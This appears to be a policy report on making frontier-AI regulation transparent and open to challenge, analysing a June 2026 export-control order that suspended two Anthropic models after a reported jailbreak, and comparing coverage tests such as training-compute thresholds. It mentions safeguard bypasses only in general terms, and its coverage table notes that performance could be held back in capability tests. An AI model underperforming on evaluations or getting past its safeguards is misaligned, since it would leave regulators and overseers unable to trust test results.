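# Transparent and legally contestable regulation of frontier AI models

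## What makes regulation transparent and open to challenge

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Governments have begun to regulate these models by requiring the companies that develop them to publish safety information, by testing the models, and occasionally by restricting one. Regulation is transparent when the government publishes its criteria, procedures, decisions and reasons. A decision is contestable when an affected party can challenge it before someone with the power to change or annul it.

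A government could in principle make regulation transparent but not open to challenge, by publishing a clear rule and allowing no appeals. It could also allow appeals under a rule it keeps secret, but this barely works in practice, because appellants would have to argue that the decision fell short of a standard they haven't seen.

### Why governments want to stop models

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, uses "frontier" for models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones, so the boundary moves with each major release. Laws need a more stable threshold, and lawmakers often base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

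The danger of hacking moved the US government to act in 2026. The law firm HSF Kramer wrote in *License to model* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos model had reportedly found ways into widely used IT systems that human researchers had missed for decades. A model that can do this can help thieves as well as a bank's security team. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that governments should therefore be able to block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can with an unsafe aircraft. He would limit this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

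Regulators also lack information about frontier models. They can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it against public science. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that they cannot do this with frontier models, because the methods are trade secrets and even the developers cannot fully explain why the models behave as they do. Regulators will therefore often want to delay a release so that they can learn about the model first. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) it has already published.

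The US government has so far improvised its regulation of frontier models. In June 2026 it used export-control law to make Anthropic cut off foreign users from two models, and the company then withdrew both for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal theory plausible but called the government's letter "standardless", and argued that Congress would have to set standards and define a process if the government intends to switch models on and off.

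### The chain of decisions

Stopping a model takes several decisions, and a regulator can get one wrong while getting the rest right. Someone has to decide which models the rules cover, how to test them, what the tests show and what to order in response. After an order, it also matters who hears an appeal and what a court may do. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) describes most of these steps in enough detail to follow, though the company was proposing rules for itself and its rivals.

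A developer is covered only if it has trained models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A designation is an official decision that a particular company or model meets thresholds like these, and a covered model is one subject to the regime's duties. The developer then tests for the four risks on Amodei's list, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted reports and the most capable models examines the results.

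Next, an agency looks for one of four violations:

- a required report or evaluation is missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the outcome;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards running.

If the agency finds a violation, it may seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers several optional checks on this power: requiring the agency to sue for any remedy instead of imposing it, forbidding the agency to act on its own view of the risk, and giving the developer fast judicial review.

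Other designs omit or combine some of these steps. OpenAI has also proposed an evaluator, but it could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology noted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A bad finding therefore need not lead to an order. Hadfield wants developers to register their models and commercial buyers to check the registration. Registration would require no particular tests, but the government could halt a model's deployment very quickly by suspending its registration.

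Disputes about different parts of a regulatory decision need different evidence. A dispute over whether the rules apply to a model may depend on how many operations were used to train it, while a dispute over test findings needs people who can rerun the tests. A developer may also accept the finding and object only to the remedy. For example, it might concede that outsiders got around its safeguards but argue that a patch within a week would have fixed the problem. An appeal body that can review only whether the rules apply could not consider that objection.

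### Two meanings of transparency

California's SB 53 is officially called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Ziosi et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*). Amodei groups it with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and describes duties that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS compared US state bills with international approaches and also found a recurring set of measures aimed at developers. The state bills that passed were the more modest ones, which were close to what the industry already did.

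These duties give the public information about companies, but they don't specify how an agency chooses which model to restrict, what evidence it needs or whether it must explain its decision. A statute can have "transparency" in its title and contain few or no duties governing how the agency makes these decisions. Information can also reach the government without reaching the public. Hadfield's registry, for example, would be confidential because its purpose is to inform the government.

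De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, shows that a regulator can make its rules public while keeping its assessment methods secret. For decades, US export controls have had public thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how the government tests. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the current federal review of frontier models, has produced no comparable public thresholds. The order does not define "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, the resulting framework was still unpublished and its coverage unclear, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

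Developer disclosure can help people challenge a regulator by giving them a separate account to compare with the regulator's. Anthropic proposes that risk reports contain enough public reasoning for an outsider to reach roughly the same conclusion as an insider.

### Second looks

In judicial review, a court examines whether a decision was lawful, fairly made and reasonable. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the American version, which rests mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The court does not substitute its own judgement for the agency's. If an agency orders a model's withdrawal without giving an adequate reason, a court can annul the order, but the agency may be free to issue the same order again with a proper explanation.

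A merits appeal goes further than judicial review. Australia's Administrative Review Council, in *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999), defines it as a fresh look at facts, law and policy by someone other than the original decision-maker, who then makes the "correct and preferable" decision. Suppose the agency bans a model outright when the law would also have allowed a first release to vetted hospitals and banks. A merits tribunal could order the staged release, whereas a court on judicial review would have to let the ban stand if it found it lawful. The Council accepted that some national-security decisions might fall outside merits review, but it preferred excluding them one at a time to a blanket exemption. A minister would exclude each decision by a certificate that stated the basis and was laid before Parliament.

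The administrative record is the evidence and reasoning that an agency had before it when it made a decision. US courts judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave for it. If an agency restricts a model in June based on one company's report, and better tests in August confirm the danger, a court must still judge the June order by that report.

Deference is the weight a court gives to an agency's judgement, and in the United States it now varies considerably with the type of question. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so a court need not accept an agency's argument that a chatbot's answer is an "export". The court will probably be slower to reject the agency's prediction that a model would help intruders shut down a power grid, because courts are sometimes especially deferential to technical and scientific predictions.

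A stay suspends a decision while the court hears the case, so a model might go back online in the first week even if the judgment takes six months. Because competitors may overtake the model within months, the ruling on the stay could matter more than the judgment. Nobody has a right to a stay. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), an immigration case available at FindLaw, the Supreme Court said that a judge should consider how likely the applicant is to win, whether the applicant would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, whether a stay would injure others, and where the public interest lies. When the government is the opponent, the last two factors merge, and a security agency will argue that its decision protects the public interest.

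Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can review only final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. A government request to hold back a launch may have no legal consequences, even if the developer feels unable to refuse. Courts also decline to review a decision when the statute behind it is so open-ended that there is "no law to apply". The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court treats this exception as narrow, but the exception shows how closely the ability to challenge a decision depends on written criteria.

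### The rule-of-law idea

Legal philosophers had made much the same connection. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller told the story of a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. He keeps his rules secret, for instance, or writes them so that nobody can understand them, applies them to past conduct, or ignores them when he decides cases. Fuller thought that a ruler who failed completely at any of these had made no law at all, rather than bad law. Joseph Raz argued in "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977) that law must be able to guide the people under it, so it should be public, clear, prospective and reasonably stable, with courts to check that officials apply it as announced. Raz added that a law can meet this test and still be bad. The rule of law therefore does not settle how strict frontier AI regulation should be, since a harsh licensing statute could satisfy it where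 a lenient informal arrangement would not.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies related ideas more to AI systems and platforms than to the agencies that regulate them. He calls for published, stable and consistently applied rules, intelligible reasons and a "credible second look". He draws on research into procedural justice, which found that people accept adverse decisions more readily when the authorities explain them. This plausibly applies to AI regulators too, in which case an agency can be right about a danger and still lose the cooperation it needs. After the June withdrawal, a cyber-law expert made that argument in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, saying that a developer that thinks the government's tests are inaccurate has little reason to volunteer for more of them.

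### Six questions for any regime

De Mooy wrote five questions for judging the federal review, and they also apply to other regimes. This report adds a sixth, which draws on her remarks about customers.

1. What makes a model covered? A developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review.
2. How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out? De Mooy wants a fixed maximum, release by default when it expires, and a closed list of outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power.
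3. Who gets access to a model under review or restriction, and by what criteria? In August 2026 roughly 100 organisations had such access in the United States, with no published test for eligibility.
4. How can a developer contest a finding? It needs written reasons and evidence, with narrow redactions for security, a stated way out of the restriction, and an appeal to a different authority.
5. What does the public learn, and when? At a minimum De Mooy asks for yearly figures on reviews, their length and their outcomes, unclassified summaries for Congress, and prompt notice of any restriction with its basis.
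6. Who other than the developer can challenge a decision?

Universities, health systems and banks build on these models, and in June they discovered that a government decision could cut off a supplier without warning. The Administrative Review Council would ordinarily let anyone whose interests a decision affects seek merits review. US courts are stricter and require a plaintiff to have standing, meaning a concrete injury of its own that the court can trace to the decision and probably remedy. A general interest in good government is not enough. Outsiders can sometimes use public-information law instead. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued over a public-information request to obtain the federal framework, as Allen (2026) reported in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

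The sixth question also covers people who think a regulator has been too lenient. US courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision *not* to take enforcement action. A developer may therefore be able to challenge an agency's decision to restrict its model in court, while people at risk from a model the agency allowed usually cannot challenge that decision.

### What each safeguard costs

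These procedures take time, and sometimes there may be very little. If attackers are already using a model to break into hospitals, a week of notice and reply gives them another week to do so. Emergency orders exist for such cases and restrict a model before the affected party has had a hearing. Time limits are risky too, because if testers need forty days to find a serious flaw and the model is released by default after thirty, it will be out before they find it. De Mooy would let the government continue a restriction under a defined legal power, but that helps only if such a power exists and officials already know enough to invoke it. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that any check tied to release will come under commercial pressure to finish fast. She would instead assess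 each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter.

Without the safeguards, mistakes and favouritism are harder to detect and undo. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that the same secrecy would let a president abuse the process. Hypothetically, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's release while approving a rival's in which the president has invested. Secrecy can also cause unfairness without bad faith. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had seen the federal framework while open-source developers had largely been left out, and firms that know the rules can plan around them. The libertarian Cato Institute is sceptical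 of government approval for models, but argues that even a vetting regime set up by Congress should provide public reasons and a chance to appeal.

Some designs reduce the conflict between acting quickly and allowing a legal challenge. Anthropic suggests that in cases of imminent catastrophic risk, an agency could immediately impose a provisional remedy that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The developer would not have to wait years for a ruling, but the court would have to assess contested technical evidence, some of it perhaps classified, before the period ran out.

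## The June 2026 order against two Claude models

The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline had no expiry date and did not need a court's approval. Anthropic's only chance to be heard was in a few phone calls on the afternoon the order arrived. Only about a day passed between the first warning and the shutdown.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with strict classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

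Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials of the launch several times and heard no objection. Anthropic did not need permission, because President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued a week before the launch, made federal review voluntary and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out.

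On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those from other companies (Fortune, 2026). The White House then had the National Security Agency look at Amazon's findings, according to Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026).

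Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic got on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. Amodei argued his case in three calls with senior officials but did not persuade them. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

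### How a limit on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs an export licence for a specific item or transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, and the department does not have to publish the letter or invite comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule.

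The June letter was far broader. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence to transfer either model to any destination in the world or to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The words "wherever located" refer to the deemed-export rule. If a company in Seattle gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer there on a work visa, US law treats this as an export to India. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. Anthropic could have responded to an ordinary export ban by blocking connections from abroad. But it had no reliable way to tell the engineer in Seattle from an American colleague, and it faced prosecution if it guessed wrong, so it switched both models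 off for everyone.

Lutnick seems to have expected this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the limit on foreigners was a way to force a recall within the US. Ordering that recall directly would have been much harder, because export law gives the Commerce Department no obvious power to stop Americans in the US from using an American company's software.

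### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the government's version on X the next day. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks's description of the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

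Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the bypass narrow and its results minor. The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government. It also said testers, including US and British government teams, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic later tried to reproduce the findings in Amazon's report with other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same software flaws. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

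Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

The published evidence therefore favours Anthropic on whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. But most of it comes from Anthropic or from someone the company had shown the report to, and the government has not published its own tests. Officials have a better argument that Anthropic should have fixed the problem anyway. In less than three weeks, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. A fix was clearly possible, but not within the 90-minute deadline,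 which Anthropic could meet only by withdrawing the models.

The government's exact concern is also unclear, because officials gave several reasons. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Another possible reason is that the White House suspected a China-linked group had already got into Mythos, according to a source cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said nobody had raised this suspicion with it. The letter itself mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*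 (2026).

These reasons call for different remedies. A better classifier deals with a jailbreak but does not make a government network more secure, and an intruder with access to Mythos 5 would not have needed to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not tell from the letter which problem it had to solve.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. Paragraph (b) lets the bureau notify an individual company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

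A ban on Chinese access would fit this provision well, but the letter also covered a bank in Toronto. The government could reply that anyone abroad might pass their access on to Beijing. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. But the firm considers it unprecedented to require a licence on these grounds for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

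The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), has no such list of countries. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies essential to national security and allows interim controls, such as informing one person that a licence is required. However, the statutory text published by Justia applies these controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) describes an interagency process with a public comment period. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

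Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues from both parties raised this point in a letter of June 18 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of the bureau, gave a partial answer in July, when he told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He said the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). He explained how the bureau sends letters, but not how Fable 5 came to be an identified technology. The government might argue that an interim control would be useless if it had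 to wait for public comment. That is a sensible policy argument, but it fits poorly with the text.

### Is remote use an export?

Both grounds also assume that Anthropic was exporting something. People who use Fable 5 send a prompt to a server and get an answer back, but they never receive the model.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its outputs, and any access to the running model. Weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the servers, so controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly any customers. It might even lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

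It is less clear whether the regulations cover a model's outputs. They define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build attack software might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular outputs, and did not specify which controlled items the models would help make.

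The third, access, is the broadest and the one that caused the shutdown. The Harvard essay points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and that the bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that companies have long relied on three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked that power, though legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power an agency already has.

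The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, then giving someone access to the model also gives away the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can slowly reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet the regulations exclude the machine-readable version from the deemed-export rule. It would be odd for slow extraction to count for AI models but not for other programs.

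There is a policy case for the government's reading even if the legal case is weak. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that "access to capability rather than possession of technology" crosses the border, and access may be enough for a foreign spy who wants to break into a power station. But closing a gap of this kind is normally Congress's job. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The two analyses written with knowledge of the letter's contents express more doubt. On June 23, a customer sued over the order, although export-control law largely exempts such decisions from ordinary court review.

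Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out a more favourable view, in which the system worked as designed because the government is meant to stop the export first and adjudicate the technical merits later. This would be a good defence if an adjudication had followed, but there was a negotiation instead.

### How the order ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met Commerce Department officials on June 15. According to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already resolved the problem. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main civilian testing body for AI, decided that Anthropic's changes were not good enough and asked for more.

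On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions.

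A third letter, on June 30, withdrew the controls on both models after 18 days. According to Spencer Fane, it recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, after an interruption of about 19 days.

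The government remained involved after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic promised officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and said it was still coordinating with them on which other partners could use Mythos 5.

### The order and the six questions

1. What makes a model covered? An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, but did not explain how to measure that level. The House members asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. Companies had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak either. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.
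2. How long could the restriction last? Indefinitely. The House members asked for the criteria and timeline for restoring access, and the controls ended when officials were satisfied.
3. Who got access in the meantime? For two weeks nobody outside the government's control of the process had a route back, and then the organisations in the annex did. The published parts of the June 26 letter give no test for getting onto the list.
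4. How could Anthropic contest the finding? The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but an applicant asks for permission under an order and does not dispute the order itself. The June 30 letter also provides for no notice, hearing or appeal if the department reimposes the controls, as Spencer Fane notes. Five senators were still asking what rebuttal and appeal process existed in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of August 3.
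5. What did the public learn, and when? Anthropic announced the order on the night it arrived, and the text came out through the press. Lutnick announced the lifting on X. In July Kessler told Congress that the government had made its own assessment of the risks, and when asked whether public rules for the whole industry would follow, he replied, "I think that's going to happen", as reported by Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*.
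6. Who else could challenge it? The government gave customers no notice and did not ask for their views, and the security experts' open letter had no formal standing. The lawsuit was the only formal challenge from a customer that the legal analyses mention.

### What the speed achieved

If the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials believed, the order prevented days or weeks of misuse that a slower process would have allowed. Within three weeks, it also led Anthropic, which had just refused to withdraw its model, to adopt a stricter classifier and promise closer cooperation. Kessler told Congress that other developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary review.

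If Anthropic was right that attackers could get the same help from other models, they lost very little. Defenders lost more, because the trusted partners who used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems went without it for two weeks, even though the reported jailbreak concerned safeguards on a different product. The senators also worried that customers would switch to Chinese models that the US government couldn't turn off. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the order, which reflects investors' expectations but doesn't show that customers switched.

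Lutnick could have avoided some of this damage and still sent the first letter on the afternoon of June 12. The June 26 letter exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff and a list of trusted organisations in a single sentence. Anthropic already had a list of partners for Mythos 5 on June 12, so the first letter could have included a similar sentence.

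## Writing the criteria that decide which models are covered

Lutnick's June letter named the two models it covered, so other developers could not tell whether the government would treat their models the same way. Rules for a whole industry need a coverage test that developers can apply to themselves. Lawmakers have mostly considered five kinds of test: training compute, measured capability, company size, a list of factors for an official to weigh, and case-by-case designation.

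### Rules, standards and vagueness

In "Rules Versus Standards" (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow explained the choice between precise and open-ended law as a matter of timing. With a rule, the lawmaker decides in advance what is allowed, such as driving at up to 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves that decision to a judge or official afterwards. Rules take more work to write because the lawmaker has to do the research first, while standards take more work to apply because people need advice about what they mean. Kaplow concluded that rules make most sense for conduct that happens often.

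Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. A few companies release a few such models a year, which favours a standard. But training each model is expensive, and the developer wants to know its duties before it spends the money. A numerical threshold for AI goes out of date much faster than a speed limit, so the lawmaker has to keep paying for the research needed to set the threshold.

Kaplow also pointed out that a standard can become more like a rule as officials apply it. If the Commerce Department had published its reasons for restricting Fable 5, the next developer could have checked whether they applied to its own model.

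The US Constitution requires laws to meet a minimum level of clarity. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court said that a law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials no real standards for enforcing it. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court relaxed this test for economic regulation, since businesses can take legal advice and ask the regulator to clarify, but it applies the test more strictly to criminal penalties. A law that threatened prison for releasing a "dangerously capable" model would be open to a vagueness challenge, whereas a limit of 10²⁶ operations would not. Much fairly loose wording would probably survive, so a drafter who wants developers to be able to plan has to be more precise than the Constitution requires.

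| Coverage test | Can a developer predict the result? | How could it avoid coverage? | How fast does the test date? | What would a court check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training | Train more efficiently, or copy a larger model's answers | Within a few years | Training logs and arithmetic |
| Measured capability | Roughly, until the model exists | Hold back performance in the tests | Slowly, though individual tests wear out | Test conditions and results, with expert help |
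| Company size | Yes, from its accounts | Move the work to a separate company | Slowly | Accounts and ownership |
| List of factors | Partly | With difficulty | Slowly | Whether the official weighed the factors sensibly |
| Case-by-case designation | No | Hardly at all | It doesn't | The official's reasons, if there are any |

### Counting operations

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that lawmakers like compute thresholds because training compute is a single quantity that a developer can estimate before training and a regulator can verify afterwards.

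Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and 20 trillion tokens of training text, where a token is a word or part of one. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to run the model on the token and four to work out how to correct it. The total is

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ threshold in US laws. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula should include only the active parameters.

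The company then usually trains the model further. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the company trains the model towards the better ones. Suppose the model writes 10 trillion tokens of answers and the company trains it on all of them. Each token takes two operations per parameter to write and six to train on, so this stage adds 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations and brings the total to 4 × 10²⁵. Nearly five times as much reinforcement learning would put the same model over the US threshold.

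A statute therefore has to specify which operations count. SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, counts those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A recital in the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, also counts those used to generate synthetic training data.

That difference can decide whether a model is covered. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a trillion-parameter model generated half of those tokens, generating them took another 10²⁵. Counting those operations moves the smaller model from well below the EU threshold to above it.

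The criteria also need a rule for companies that adapt someone else's model, or a startup could take on a large developer's duties by making a small change. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered an adapted version of a covered model only if the adaptation itself used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 200-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, that threshold would be 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

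A court can easily check the arithmetic behind a compute threshold, but only the developer has the inputs. A writer quoted in Willison (2025) said Anthropic had contacted them to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but outsiders had no way to check the count. A regulator that relies on a compute threshold therefore needs the power to demand training logs.

### A clear line in the wrong place

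Anthropic's chief science officer gave the best evidence so far that a compute threshold can miss its target. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on the post noted that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

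Some models at the frontier are therefore not "frontier models" under a law that sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In California, a company that has trained at least one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. Frontier developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model, but not on models below the threshold. A rival that matched those models with equally efficient methods, and had never trained a model above the threshold, would have no duties under the law.

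*Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better training methods weaken the link between compute and capability because they produce the same capability with fewer operations. The compute threshold also doesn't count operations after training, so a developer can improve a model's answers by running it for longer on each one without adding to the total.

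David Sacks, who has left the Trump administration, objects that a lower threshold would cover too many companies. In October 2026 he wrote that a draft bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later said this threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

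Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison. Some Claude models that advanced the frontier exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by less than a factor of ten, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Sacks's argument is stronger for the future, since cheaper chips will let more startups exceed any fixed compute threshold. But if the bill includes the revenue or spending test from Anthropic's published framework, most of those startups would remain exempt.

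The harm from a misplaced threshold depends on what coverage entails. SB 53 mostly requires documents, so a startup covered by mistake has to do some extra paperwork. In November 2026, California officials recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If those measures applied only above the present threshold, the state might be unable to shut down a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below it.

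### Measuring capability instead

A capability test classifies a model directly by what it can do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, covered models with tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. It covered a model even if the developer had added safeguards. Under that definition, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have been classified the same way because they share an underlying model. Amazon's jailbreak would have been relevant to deciding what to do about Fable 5, but not to classifying it.

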